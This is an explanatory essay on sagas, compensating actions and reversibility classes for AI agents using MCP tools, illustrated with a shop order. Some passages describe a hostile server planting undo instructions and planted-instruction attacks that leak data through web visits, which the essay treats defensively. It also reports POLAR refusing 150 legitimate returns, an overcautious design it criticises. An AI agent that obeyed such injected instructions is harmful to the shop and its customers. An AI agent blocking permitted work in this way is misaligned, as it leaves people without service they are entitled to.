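Idempotency keys stop the shop from charging twice, but they don't help when the charge succeeds and the courier then has no van. A saga deals with this by pairing each step with a compensation and running the compensations in reverse order if a later step fails. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced the idea in 1987 for database work that takes too long to run as a single transaction.

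### The guarantee

Salem (2018), in *Sagas*, defines a saga as a sequence of transactions T1 to Tn, each with a compensating transaction, C1 to Cn, that is responsible for undoing its effects. Every step commits separately. The saga as a whole must end in one of two ways. Either all the steps commit in order:

T1, T2, …, Tn

Or only the first j steps commit, where j is less than n, and their compensations follow in reverse:

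T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

The step that failed needs no compensation, because its own transaction has already removed any partial work. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992) explain in *ACTA* that the last step doesn't need one either, because the saga has succeeded once that step commits. They also point out that a compensation undoes a step's effects "from a semantic point of view" and may leave the database in a different state from the original.

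The compensations run in reverse order because later steps often build on earlier ones. Colombo and Pace, in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, describe an online bookshop that takes books out of stock and then packs them. If the order fails, the shop has to unpack the books before it can put them back in stock.

Running the compensations is called backward recovery. In forward recovery, the saga keeps the completed steps and tries again to finish, for example by waiting an hour and asking the courier for a van again. Forward recovery makes sense if the courier's booking system is down, and backward recovery if the courier doesn't serve the customer's address. Some older writing uses the terms differently. Colombo and Pace trace compensation to work that counted it as forward recovery because it corrects the present state instead of returning to a saved one.

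### A failed courier booking

For the lamp order, the steps are to reserve the stock (T1), charge the card (T2), book the courier (T3) and email the customer (T4). Suppose the card processor takes a 3-dollar fee from the shop for each payment and keeps it after a refund. If the courier has no van, the saga runs like this:

| Event | Lamps available | Paid by the customer | Fee paid by the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
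| Before the order | 10 | 0 dollars | 0 dollars |
| T1: reserve a lamp | 9 | 0 dollars | 0 dollars |
| T2: charge the card | 9 | 120 dollars | 3 dollars |
| T3: the courier booking fails | 9 | 120 dollars | 3 dollars |
| C2: refund the charge | 9 | 0 dollars | 3 dollars |
| C1: release the lamp | 10 | 0 dollars | 3 dollars |

The saga's guarantee holds, but the shop has lost 3 dollars. If one in 200 of its 10,000 daily orders fails at this step, the shop loses 150 dollars a day.

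A compensation can do more than reverse its step. When Colombo and Pace's example bookshop puts books back in stock, it also emails the customer to explain that the order failed. The lamp order needs a similar message, because the customer's card statement will show a charge and a refund.

### Which steps should come first

The shop could avoid the fee by booking the courier before charging the card. But if the card is then declined, a courier is already on the way to collect an unpaid lamp, and the shop may not be able to cancel the booking.

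Zhang, Nodine and Bhargava (2001), in *Global Scheduling for Flexible Transactions in Heterogeneous Distributed Database Systems*, give a general rule for such choices. They sort steps into three types:

- A compensatable step has effects that a later action can undo.
- A retriable step is certain to succeed if the system repeats it often enough. Paying money into a bank account is usually retriable because accounts have no upper limit. Withdrawing money isn't, because the balance may be too low.
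- A pivot is neither. An example is buying a non-refundable plane ticket, which nobody can undo and which may never be available.

Compensatable steps should come first, then the pivot, then the retriable steps. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* describes the pivot as the "point of no return". Until the pivot commits, the saga can be undone because every completed step has a compensation. Afterwards, it can only go forward, so every remaining step must be one that will eventually succeed.

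If the courier doesn't accept cancellations, the courier booking is the pivot of the lamp order. The reservation and the charge belong before it, and the confirmation email after it, since the shop can retry the email until the mail server accepts it. If cancellation is free, the shop can book the van before charging the card and avoid paying fees on orders that no courier will deliver.

The rule allows at most one pivot. If the customer paid by a transfer that the shop couldn't return, the payment and the courier booking would both be pivots, and whichever came first couldn't be undone if the other failed. Zhang and colleagues partly solve this problem by allowing alternative steps. In their example, a traveller with a non-refundable ticket would like a rental car but will accept a limousine. The shop could try a second courier if the first has no van. The last alternative should be sure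 to work, such as keeping the lamp at the counter for the customer to collect.

### When a compensation fails

A compensation can fail no matter how many times the system retries it, although Zhang and colleagues assume that persistent retries will succeed. For example, if the customer has closed the card account, every refund attempt may return the same permanent error.

Other people's actions can make a step impossible to compensate. For example, a transfer might pay 100 dollars into an account at another bank and then have to be reversed. If the account's owner has already spent the money, taking it back would push the balance below zero, which the bank forbids. A developer deciding whether a step can be compensated therefore has to consider what others might do before the compensation runs.

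Temporal, which makes software for running long workflows, recommends limiting the time for each attempt at a compensation but not the total time across attempts. Its *Saga Pattern* also recommends alerting a person if a compensation keeps failing. The sample code logs a failed compensation and still runs the remaining ones.

This works well for the lamp order, because the shop can release the reservation while an employee sorts out the refund, but it is the wrong approach when one compensation depends on another. Colombo and Pace note that if the bookshop fails to unpack an order, it makes no sense to increase the stock count. Similarly, if the courier can't recall a lamp that is already on a van, the shop shouldn't put that lamp back on sale. The saga's record should therefore show which compensations have to wait for others.

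Some steps need no compensation. Temporal's example opens a customer account in four steps, and if a later step fails, the code leaves the empty account in place because it does no harm.

### Steps with an unknown outcome

The guarantee depends on knowing which steps have committed. Suppose the charge times out and the host abandons the order. The host has to refund the money only if the processor took it. In Chrysanthis and Ramamritham's formal model, a compensation can begin only after its step has committed, but the timeout doesn't show whether the charge did. In the German lecture slides *Verteilte Transaktionen für Microservices*, Braun treats this as a special case in which a step has a start entry but no end entry.

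Temporal recommends registering each compensation before its step runs. The compensation will then run whether the step succeeded, the step failed or the reply was lost, so it has to work even when there is nothing to undo. A refund tool that finds no charge should report success, because the customer is owed nothing. If it reports an error instead, the saga may retry forever or escalate the refund to an employee.

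Temporal also allows a developer to register the compensation after the step, if the step always happens completely or not at all. That condition isn't quite enough, because a card charge can succeed in full and its reply can still get lost. The host then sees an error and registers no compensation, so the customer doesn't get the 120 dollars back.

If the reply to the charge is lost, the host doesn't have the payment identifier it contained. The refund tool should therefore accept the charge's idempotency key, `A-1001/charge/1`, to identify the payment.

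The compensation also needs its own key, such as `A-1001/refund/1`, because its reply can get lost too. A card processor may well refuse to refund more than the customer paid, but a stock server often has no such check. If the release tool adds one lamp to the count and the host calls it twice, the count rises from nine to eleven, even though the warehouse has only ten lamps.

An unknown outcome is most serious at the pivot. If the courier booking times out and the courier doesn't accept cancellations, the saga should continue if the booking exists and undo its earlier steps if it doesn't. If the host wrongly assumed that the booking had failed and issued a refund, the customer would get the lamp for free. The host should repeat the booking with the same key until it gets a definite answer, and only then decide whether to continue or undo.

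### A charge that arrives after its refund

A late commit can defeat even a saga that follows all this advice:

1. At 14:02 the host sends the charge, and the request gets stuck in a queue.
2. At 14:03 the host gives up and calls the refund tool, which finds no charge and reports success.
3. At 14:04 the host releases the lamp and marks the order as undone.
4. At 14:10 the original request reaches the payment service, which charges the card 120 dollars.

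The customer has now paid for a lamp that the shop won't send, and nothing in the shop's own record would prompt anyone to look into it.

The refund tool can prevent this by storing a marker when it finds no charge, so that the service refuses the charge if it arrives later. Assuming again that the payment server keeps payments in its own database, the tool could work like this:

```
refund(caller, charge_key, refund_key):
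    begin transaction
        try to insert (caller, refund_key)
        if it already exists: return the stored result
        try to insert (caller, charge_key) marked "cancelled"
        if it already exists with a payment: record a refund
        store the result with refund_key
    commit
    return the result
```

The charging tool described earlier also begins by inserting the charge's key, and the database accepts each key only once. If the charging tool inserts the key first, the refund finds a payment and returns the money. If the refund inserts it first, the charging tool finds the key marked "cancelled" and makes no charge.

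The service must keep the marker for longer than any request can be delayed. If the payment server passes charges on to a card processor, the processor must also let the server cancel a charge by its key, since the original request may be delayed between the two.

Without such a tool, the host shouldn't mark the order as undone. It can mark the charge as unresolved, check the processor's list of payments later and refund anything that turns up. Unless the processor guarantees a maximum delay, the shop has to keep comparing its orders with the processor's payments.

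### What other customers see in the meantime

A database transaction hides its intermediate states, but a saga doesn't. Each step's changes become visible as soon as the step commits, and other people may act on them before the saga fails. Suppose the shop has one lamp left:

| Time | The first order | A second customer |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Reserves the last lamp, so the count is zero | |
| 14:03 | Charges the card | Sees "out of stock" and buys a lamp elsewhere |
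| 14:05 | The courier refuses, and the shop refunds the charge | |
| 14:06 | Releases the lamp, so the count is one | Has already gone |

Engineers call this a dirty read because the second customer saw a change that the saga later reversed. If the shop also has a purchasing agent that orders 50 more lamps whenever the count reaches zero, that order stands after the release, and none of the first saga's compensations cover it.

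Microsoft lists several countermeasures, three of which suit the order desk. With a semantic lock, the stock server marks the lamp as reserved but not yet sold, so the website can show the second customer that it may become available again. Rereading means checking a value again immediately before acting on it, which is especially useful for agents because "out of stock" stays in a model's context long after the count has changed. Commutative updates, such as adding and subtracting, give the same result in any order.

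Commutative updates conflict with the earlier advice to prefer tools that set a value because they are safer to repeat. Suppose the shop has ten lamps, the agent reserves one, and another customer buys one, leaving eight. If the agent's reservation is released by setting the count back to ten, the other customer's purchase is erased, but adding one gives the correct count of nine. Temporal's *Compensating Actions, Part of a Complete Breakfast with Sagas* gives the same reason for not returning a database to an earlier snapshot. The safest release tool adds one and takes an idempotency key, so a retry doesn't add another.

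### Where the saga's record lives

Some program has to record which steps have committed and which compensations are due. Microsoft describes two arrangements. In choreography, each service reacts to events from the others, without a central coordinator. In orchestration, a central program sends every request, tracks the results and runs the compensations. MCP servers don't have access to each other's exchanges, so orchestration suits the lamp order, and the host is the natural place to run it.

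The removal of sessions changes little here, since no session ever covered the whole order. But the host can't rely on the model's context, which may be lost, so it needs a durable record, with an entry written before each call and completed afterwards:

```
order    step      status    result   compensation
A-1001   reserve   done      res_12   release(A-1001/reserve/1)
A-1001   charge    done      pay_77   refund(A-1001/charge/1)
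A-1001   courier   started            cancel(A-1001/courier/1)
```

This record is for a courier that does accept cancellations. If the host crashes at this point, an ordinary program can read the three lines and undo the order without calling the model.

A team can build such a record itself or use a durable execution engine, which records each completed step of a workflow so that the workflow can resume after a crash. With Temporal, one such engine, a developer writes the workflow as ordinary code. After a crash, another machine reruns that code from the beginning, but the engine supplies the saved result of each completed step instead of performing the step again. The code rebuilds its list of compensations as it reruns, then continues from where it stopped. In an agent's workflow, the engine also has to save the model's responses, since the model may choose a different action if it gets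 the same question again.

Durable execution still requires idempotency keys, because the engine can repeat a step if a crash happens before it saves the result. Temporal therefore recommends keys for both steps and compensations. It also assures users that compensations will run after a crash, but they can still fail, for example when a refund goes to a closed card account.

If an employee stops the agent halfway through an order, the stop can also block the compensations. In Temporal, a cancelled workflow can't start new steps, so its compensations would fail immediately. The sample code avoids this by running them in a separate scope that the cancellation doesn't affect. The order desk's stop button should likewise block any new charge or booking but allow the refund.

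### Undo instructions in every reply

A host can register a compensation only if it has one for the tool being called. This is easy when the same team wrote the host and the servers, but an MCP host may connect to a server its developers have never seen.

Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025), in *NaSh*, suggest that services supply the missing information themselves. NaSh is a design for a command shell that takes instructions in ordinary language, and most of it concerns files on a single computer. For calls to outside services, they propose that developers write an undo routine for each operation and that every reply include an "undo context". This would contain the information needed to start the undo and any limits on it, such as a deadline. For the lamp, a payment server's reply might look like this:

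```
{"payment_id": "pay_77",
 "undo": {"tool": "refund",
          "arguments": {"charge_key": "A-1001/charge/1"},
          "deadline": "2027-03-05T14:02:00Z",
          "not_returned": "3 dollar processing fee"}}
```

The idea fits a stateless protocol well because the server doesn't have to keep session state for the caller. The host can save the reply and send the undo request months later, to any copy of the server. The host could also show an employee the deadline and the fee.

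When one service calls others, NaSh would combine their undo contexts, for example by choosing the earliest deadline. Suppose a single `place_order` tool charges the card and books the courier, and the shop can get a refund for 90 days but can cancel the courier only until 14:35. The combined deadline is 14:35. This is correct for undoing the whole order, but it doesn't show that a refund remains possible for 90 days. A list of separate deadlines would be longer but more useful.

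The host also loses the undo context if the reply to the charge is lost, which is when that context is most needed. A service that accepts idempotency keys can return the same reply, including the undo context, when the call is retried. A server could also name the undo tool in the original tool's description, which the host reads before making any call, and use the reply only for details such as the deadline.

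A host should check the undo instructions a server returns against the same rules as any other call, because a hostile server could describe a payment to itself as the way to undo a price lookup. The host should probably also reject undo instructions that name another server's tool.

Gyawali and colleagues propose this as future work and acknowledge that some operations can't be undone. An MCP server could already include such a block in its results as ordinary data, but a general-purpose host would use it only if servers agreed on a format.

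### Two systems that apply these ideas to agents

In *SagaLLM*, Chang and Geng (2025) built a saga system for groups of language-model agents. The system pairs each operation with a compensation and stores the operation's inputs, results and reasoning outside the models' contexts. It also stores which operations depend on which, so that it can work out what to cancel after a failure. Separate agents check the plans, because Chang and Geng consider models poor judges of their own work.

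In one example of this design, the system books a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. After the user approves an itinerary, the system makes five bookings in order: a flight, a hotel, a train, another hotel and the flight home. If a booking fails, it cancels the earlier ones under each company's cancellation policy, replans the affected part of the trip and asks the user to approve the new version.

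In one of their tests, in March 2025, the models had to schedule airport pickups and cooking for a family dinner so that everyone could eat at 6 p.m. and somebody was always home to watch the oven. The system then reported that one traveller would land three hours late. Claude 3.7's new schedule left the oven unattended, allowed 30 minutes for a one-hour drive, cut the two hours needed for side dishes to 90 minutes and moved dinner to 6:30. GPT-o1 kept to all the constraints but added half an hour for traffic that nobody had mentioned.

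SagaLLM stores each person's situation and all the constraints outside the conversation. When the delay is announced, the system returns to the last saved state, cancels the outdated part of the schedule and plans again. Two checking agents, one for travel and one for food, work with very short contexts so they don't lose track of the constraints themselves.

This is a reasonable argument for keeping a saga's record away from the model, although newer models may no longer make the same mistakes. The test provides little evidence about compensation, because the dinner schedule existed only inside the system, so cancelling part of it had no consequences outside it and could not fail. The test did not include a refund whose reply was lost or a courier who had already left.

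STRATUS (Chen et al., 2025) is a group of language-model agents that repair failures in running cloud services, with separate agents for detecting a failure, diagnosing it and attempting a repair. A safety rule called transactional no-regression requires that a repair attempt never leave the service worse than before. If an attempt makes things worse, STRATUS undoes it and can then try another. On two sets of simulated cloud failures, AIOpsLab and ITBench, it succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents.

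*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of cloud reliability research, compares this rule to a rollback mechanism. The survey found that evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, and it found only one production study of agent applications.

The rule would be harder to apply at the order desk. An operator can measure whether a cloud service is healthier than it was a minute ago, and can often reverse a configuration change with another command. A lamp order has no comparable measure. An order that is charged but not booked leaves the customer worse off than no order, yet every successful order passes through that state.

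### Who should write the compensations

A saga can work even when an agent's steps aren't known in advance. Temporal's sample code adds compensations to a list one at a time, and a host can do the same as the model calls tools. Developers have to write a compensation for each tool, so at most 20 for a shop with 20 tools, but they don't need to anticipate every sequence of calls.

The rule about step order is harder to keep, because the model may book a non-cancellable courier before charging the card. The host can label each tool as compensatable, pivot or retriable, and hold back a call to a pivot until the model has listed its remaining steps. If any of those steps could fail permanently, the host can tell the model to do them first. The model may still change its plan, so for expensive pivots the shop may prefer to ask an employee.

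Alternatively, the model could work out the compensations itself after a failure. It could then handle cases the developers didn't foresee, such as a customer who would rather wait until Tuesday than get a refund, or a tool nobody has written a compensation for. But the model's account of earlier steps may be incomplete by then, and nobody can test the compensation beforehand. A mistaken compensation is a new effect that also needs compensating.

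The evidence favours fixed compensations, but only indirectly. In Li's experiment, frontier models often duplicated late commits, and a model that can't tell whether a charge will still go through is badly placed to decide whether to refund it. Sah and colleagues designed their benchmark, which has 36 workflows and 36 fault scenarios in eight business areas, to distinguish completing a task from recovering from a fault partway through. An agent that books couriers flawlessly when nothing fails may therefore still be bad at undoing an order.

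For payments, stock and bookings, the shop should write the compensations in advance and have the host run them from its record. The model can help decide whether to continue the saga or undo it, for example by finding a second courier or asking the customer about Tuesday. If a tool has no compensation, the model can propose one, but an employee should approve it before the host runs it.

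## When does an undo action restore the earlier state?

A refund only has to leave the customer in an acceptable position, but people usually expect an undo command for a file, a database row or a stock count to restore the exact earlier state. Whether it does depends on what somebody saved beforehand, what the agent is allowed to change, and what other people did in the meantime.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

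In *Can You Undo It?* (2026), Waghmare and Sufi list three conditions for exact restoration:

1. A version history, or a copy made before the action, holds the earlier state in full.
2. The agent already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An undo action restores the earlier state only if the old value was saved, the agent has permission to write it back, and no one has acted on the new value. Suppose an agent overwrites a customer's delivery instructions with those from another order. If the shop's database keeps every version, the old text still exists, but the agent can't restore it by itself if only an administrator may do so. And if the driver has already followed the new instructions and left the order at the wrong door, restoring the text doesn't correct the delivery. An audit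 log often meets only the first condition, because it contains the old value but doesn't give the agent permission to write it back.

Recording the earlier state in full is harder than it sounds. *Compensation methods to support generic graph editing*, by Even and Spelt, describes undo methods for a document editor, including one for a method that adds a link to a set. If the link is already in the set, adding it changes nothing, but an undo that always deletes the link would remove one that an earlier call had added. The add method therefore returns whether it changed anything, and the undo method takes that result as an input. Similarly, if the order desk's agent adds a customer to a mailing list, the host has to save the tool's reply as well as the request, or an undo may remove a customer who was already on the list.

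Whether an undo action restores a state "exactly as it was" also depends on which data one compares. Colombo and Pace point out that deleting an entry from an index perfectly compensates for inserting it if one considers only the index's contents, although the stored bits have very probably changed. Anyone who calls an action restorable should therefore specify which data must match. For the lamp, the stock count would have to match, but the stock server's log should keep both the reservation and the release.

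### Other people's later work

Restoring the earlier state can do damage. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* warns that an application can't simply roll data back, because other users may have changed it since.

Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, dealt with this problem for databases. They wanted to undo a transaction that had affected others without also having to undo all the others. Call the transaction T, its compensation C, and the later transactions that use values T can write D. The simplest requirement, as Even and Spelt restate it, covers the case where nothing happens between T and C:

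C(T(s)) = s, for every state s of the database

Colombo and Pace's stronger requirement covers the case where an action T could affect something else, D. The compensation C is sound if D has the same outcome whether T ran and C later undid it, or T never ran.

In the lamp order, T subtracts one from the stock count and C adds one, so the first requirement always holds. Suppose D is a customer who buys a lamp if one is available and otherwise leaves:

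| Lamps at the start | If the agent never reserves one | If the agent reserves one, the customer visits, and the agent releases it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The customer buys a lamp, leaving 9 | The customer buys a lamp, leaving 9 |
| 1 | The customer buys the lamp, leaving 0 | The customer leaves, and 1 lamp remains |

The same release tool is sound with ten lamps and unsound with one, so a developer can't certify it once for all cases.

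Even and Spelt describe a test for whether an undo is safe after a later operation. It is safe if the result would have been the same had the later operation come first. The order of the customer and the agent makes no difference when there are ten lamps, but when there is only one, whoever comes first gets it. A host can apply a rough version of this test by checking whether anyone has changed the same data since the agent did. It usually can't detect people who only read the data, such as the customer who saw "out of stock" and left.

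### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, so that a host can decide before a call whether to ask a person. The examples in the last column apply their definitions to the order desk.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | At the order desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | Look up the lamp's price |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the earlier state, with all three conditions met | Act, then notify | Reserve one of ten lamps |
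| R2, compensable | A known action that reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Charge the card, with a 3-dollar fee if refunded |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Send out a van |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act without approval | Email the customer |

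A call with several effects gets the class of its worst one, and a call the system doesn't recognise counts as R4. Messages to outsiders always count as R4, even if the sender can delete the stored copy, and no local setting can lower their class. This is strict for a shop, because its customers are outsiders. A shop with 10,000 orders a day would have to get a person to approve 10,000 confirmation emails, or authorise them in advance as a group.

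The class can also depend on the arguments. A tool that runs any database query gets the class of the worst query it could run, though a rule may lower the class for narrowly defined types of safe query. A query that begins with `SELECT`, the usual command for reading data, can still be unsafe because it can call a function that changes data.

A company can move a private file edit into R1 by having its software save a copy first. The company has to specify what the copy contains, how to restore it and how long to keep it. If the software can't confirm the copy before the call, the edit goes back to its original class. The classifier only checks for this confirmation, so the company has to build the backup itself.

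The registry published with the classes covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers:

| Class | Number of tools | Rounded share |
|---|---|---|
| No effect (R0) | 333 | 62% |
| Restorable (R1) | 31 | 6% |
| Compensable (R2) | 18 | 3% |
| Hard to recover (R3) | 39 | 7% |
| Irreversible (R4) | 115 | 21% |

More than half of the 203 tools that change something count as irreversible, and only 31 count as restorable. These are draft judgments made with AI assistance, and they describe what the tools can do, not how often agents use them.

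### What happened when the undo commands ran

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether particular undo methods work. In the first test, an agent edited a text file and a colleague sometimes edited it afterwards. They tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit on four versions of the file, and all four versions gave the same results:

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file from a copy | Restore it only if nobody has changed it since | Merge the changes |
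|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | The colleague's work is lost | Left for a person | The agent's edit goes, the colleague's stays |
| A colleague edits the same line | The colleague's work is lost | Left for a person | Left for a person |

Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight runs that included a later edit. Merging preserved the most work, but it needs the saved copy to tell the two people's changes apart.

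The second test used Git, a program that tracks versions of files and saves changes in steps called commits. Its "soft reset" command undoes the latest commit without touching the files, so the registry puts the `git_commit` tool in R1. In the ordinary case, the reset restored everything the test measured. When the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, which combines two lines of work, the reset brought back the files but not the markers that Git uses to detect an unfinished merge.

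When a colleague had committed after the agent, the same command undid the wrong commit. It removed the colleague's commit, which was now the latest, and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on disk. Checking first whether the latest commit was still the agent's prevented this, because the undo was left to a person when it wasn't.

In SQLite, a small database program, the agent created a table and then deleted it as the undo. This normally restored the database, although a table with automatic numbering left an empty internal table behind. But if another user had added a row before the undo, deleting the table deleted that row too, and the database still matched its original state exactly. A test that compared only the states before and after would have passed this undo, so a tester also has to check that later work survived.

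Another SQLite tool saved each change before it replied, so the database's own rollback command had nothing left to roll back. The test program could still reverse the change if it had noted the old value. Suppose the agent moves the lamp from shelf B4 to shelf C1 in the stock records. A safe undo looks like this:

```
UPDATE stock SET shelf = 'B4'
WHERE item = 'lamp' AND shelf = 'C1'
```

If a colleague has since moved the lamp to D2, no row matches and the database changes nothing. In the tests, this kind of undo preserved later changes to the same row and to other rows. It could still reverse a colleague's deliberate choice if they moved the lamp away and then back to C1, because the value would look unchanged. The version numbers that Munjal recommends would reveal those moves.

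The Git and SQLite tests cover 16 situations, each tried with two pieces of text. Waghmare and Sufi chose the situations to test specific claims about undoing, so the results show that these failures happen but not how often. They also made the later changes one at a time and never during an undo, when a conflict would be harder to detect.

### Why MCP's hints can't express compensation

An MCP server can already describe its tools with four true-or-false hints. Model Context Protocol (2026) listed them with their defaults in a March post. Unless the developer says otherwise, a host should assume that a tool is not read-only, may be destructive, is not safe to repeat and interacts with outside systems. According to MCP Blog (2026), an unofficial site, "destructive" covers deleting and overwriting, but not additive changes such as creating and appending.

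That distinction doesn't match the question of whether anyone can undo the change:

| Tool | What it does | `destructiveHint` | Can the shop reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `charge_card` | Adds a payment | false | Only by a refund, which costs 3 dollars |
| `send_receipt` | Adds a message | false | Not once somebody has read it |
| `update_address`, with a version history | Overwrites an address | true | Yes, if the agent may restore it and nobody has used the new one |

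All three hints are accurate, but a host that relied on them would be most careful with the only tool whose effect it could fully undo. `readOnlyHint` doesn't help either, because it is false for all three tools. No hint can hold the name of a refund tool, its fee or its deadline.

To measure the difference, Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their own classes. A read-only tool became R0, and any other tool that deals with outside systems became R4. Among the rest, destructive tools became R3 and the others R1, so no tool could become R2. They found comparable hints for 481 of the 536 tools, and the translated class differed from the registry's for 118 of those 481.

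The missing R2 directly explains only 13 of the 118 differences. The hints put 11 of these compensable tools in R4 and two in R1. A larger cause is the translation rule Waghmare and Sufi chose, which treats every outside change as irreversible. It put 81 tools, including those 11, in a higher class than the registry did, and a milder rule would have produced a different count.

The differences between the hints and the registry matter most when they change whether the agent has to ask for approval. If a host asks for approval at R2 and above, following the hints would mean asking about 41 tools that the registry lists as safe and not asking about 20 that it lists as risky. Ten of those 20 have a read-only hint but are listed as irreversible in the registry. The registry may be wrong about some of them, but a company would be wise to check all ten before letting an agent use them freely.

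The hints may still change, as there are six separate proposals to revise them, according to the charter of the Model Context Protocol's interest group on tool annotations. Adding another true-or-false value wouldn't be enough for compensation, because a host needs to know which tool to call, with which arguments and by when. NaSh would put undo instructions containing this information in every reply.

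### How reliable the labels are

Sufi, one of the two people who created the classes, reviewed 150 of the registry's labels. For 139 of the 148 tools that received a rating, an AI proposed the rating and Sufi approved it as part of a batch. The ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, or 51 percent. They were stricter for 67 and more lenient for six.

The 51 percent agreement somewhat understates the registry's accuracy, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the much larger R0 group. Weighting each class by its size in the registry raises agreement to about 74 percent. But agreement is lowest for the tools labeled restorable in the registry, where an agent most needs a reliable answer. The review confirmed that label for only one of these 31 tools, and rated 15 as compensable, 10 as hard to recover and five as irreversible.

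Waghmare and Sufi trace the disagreements partly to different assumptions about whether outsiders might have seen a change and who can carry out the recovery. These are the second and third conditions for restoration, and both depend on the company that uses the tool. Two careful reviewers could therefore label the same tool differently and each be right for their own company. The review doesn't measure how often that happens, because it had no second, independent reviewer and the AI's suggestions contained errors. For example, the AI proposed R0 for a browser search tool after missing an option that writes the results to a file.

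A company can use the registry as a starting list, but it should check each R1 label against its own backups and permissions before letting an agent act on it.

### How often the agent would have to ask

More precise classes should reduce how often an agent has to stop for approval. To test this, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on two sets of simulated office and customer-service tasks. Nobody was attacking the agent in 1,209 of the runs, and the system would have paused those runs 1,904 times, or at about one in five tool calls.

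Asking for approval before every write would have caused 1,895 pauses, so the five classes did not reduce interruptions. Few of the recorded writes qualified as R1, and the agent had no approved budget for R2 actions in the test. Approving all charges up to 200 dollars in advance would reduce pauses at an order desk, but the replay doesn't show by how much.

The system did better at catching attacks. In the other 949 runs, the agent read text containing planted instructions, and in 29 of them the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action. The system would have paused all 29, while the simple rule would have paused only 18. The system caught more because of an extra check, much like the earlier rule about emailing receipts after reading customer data. Once the agent has read any data, the check raises to R4 any call that could send data out, unless all the destinations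 are on an approved list. The check keeps its own record of what the agent has read, so it doesn't need an MCP session.

All 11 additional catches depend on counting a web page visit as a way to send data out, which is reasonable because a web address can carry stolen data to whoever runs the site. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading, the system caught only 18 attacks, the same as the simple rule. The benefit came from tracking possible leaks, and the reversibility of the agent's writes contributed nothing measurable.

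### Searching for an inverse before acting

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, go further and refuse a call unless their software can find a way to undo it. An expert first writes down how each tool relates to the others, for example that `release` reverses `reserve`. Before each call that would change something, the software looks for a sequence of inverse actions and gives each action a score between 0 and 1:

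- An exact inverse scores w, the expert's confidence in it. Some inverses count only if a condition holds in the current data.
- A compensation scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for costs such as a cancellation fee.
- An action that nobody can undo scores 0.

The sequence gets the lowest score of any action in it, and the software refuses the call if that score is below 0.80. Suppose the expert gives the lamp's release a confidence of 1, and the refund a confidence of 0.95 with a loss of 0.1. The release then scores 1 and the refund scores 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, so the agent may reserve the lamp and charge the card. If the courier doesn't accept cancellations, the booking scores 0 and the software refuses it. But every successful order needs that booking, so the shop couldn't deliver a lamp unless a person overrode the refusal.

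The tests show the same weakness. Kang and colleagues ran six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with 150 runs for each combination. Three of the models scored as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Airline, without and with POLAR | Shop, without and with POLAR | Telephone company, without and with POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35, 0.46 | 0.21, 0.11 | 0.03, 0.07 |
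| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53, 0.45 | 0.46, 0.21 | 0.09, 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66, 0.54 | 0.38, 0.17 | 0.33, 0.27 |

Scores improved in eight of the 18 combinations: four at the airline, three at the telephone company and one in the shop. The four weaker models at the airline gained the most. In the shop, POLAR stopped gpt-oss-120B 150 times from processing returns of delivered items. Returns are hard to reverse, but many customers want them.

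Even the gains at the airline may have little to do with the search for inverses. Kang and colleagues also tested a variant that allowed only exact inverses. The airline's tools had none, so the software refused almost every change. Qwen3-8B's score rose by 0.087 in that variant and by 0.080 with the full method. Refusing nearly everything worked about as well, perhaps because a weak model makes many changes it shouldn't. The scores also measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm, and the software never carried out the inverse sequences it found.

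POLAR's written relations are still useful without the refusals. If the host shows an employee the planned undo and its weakest step before an expensive call, the employee can decide whether to take the risk.

### Undoing part of a task

Zhai and colleagues use reversibility for another purpose, which is deciding how much to undo when a user changes a request halfway through. They have four classes, which correspond roughly to those in the other two systems:

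| Effect of the action | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Idempotent | R0 | Not scored |
| Exact inverse exists | Reversible | R1 | Exact inverse, sometimes with a condition |
| Compensation exists | Compensable | R2 | Compensation with a loss |
| Recovery needs a person or unlimited effort | No separate class | R3 | No separate class |
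| No way back | Irreversible | R4 | Score of 0 |

They use "idempotent" more narrowly than usual, only for actions that change nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file.

Their classes also don't account for changes made by other people. They give creating and deleting a file as an example of an exact inverse, but that is true only if nobody has added anything to the file in between, as the SQLite test showed for tables.

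When the user changes a request, their method has three steps:

1. Find the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request.
2. Keep everything before that action, and undo that action and everything after it as far as possible.
3. Plan the rest of the task again from there.

Suppose an agent has reserved a lamp, charged the customer's card, booked a courier and emailed the customer, who then asks for delivery to another address. The courier booking is the first action that conflicts with the new address. The agent keeps the reservation and the payment, cancels the courier and emails the customer a correction.

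In 1,008 simulated runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, the partial method gave results almost as good as undoing everything and starting again. A second model rated the outcomes 3.07 out of 5 for the partial method, 3.17 for a full restart, and 1.99 for ignoring the user's change. The partial method discarded 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for a full restart.

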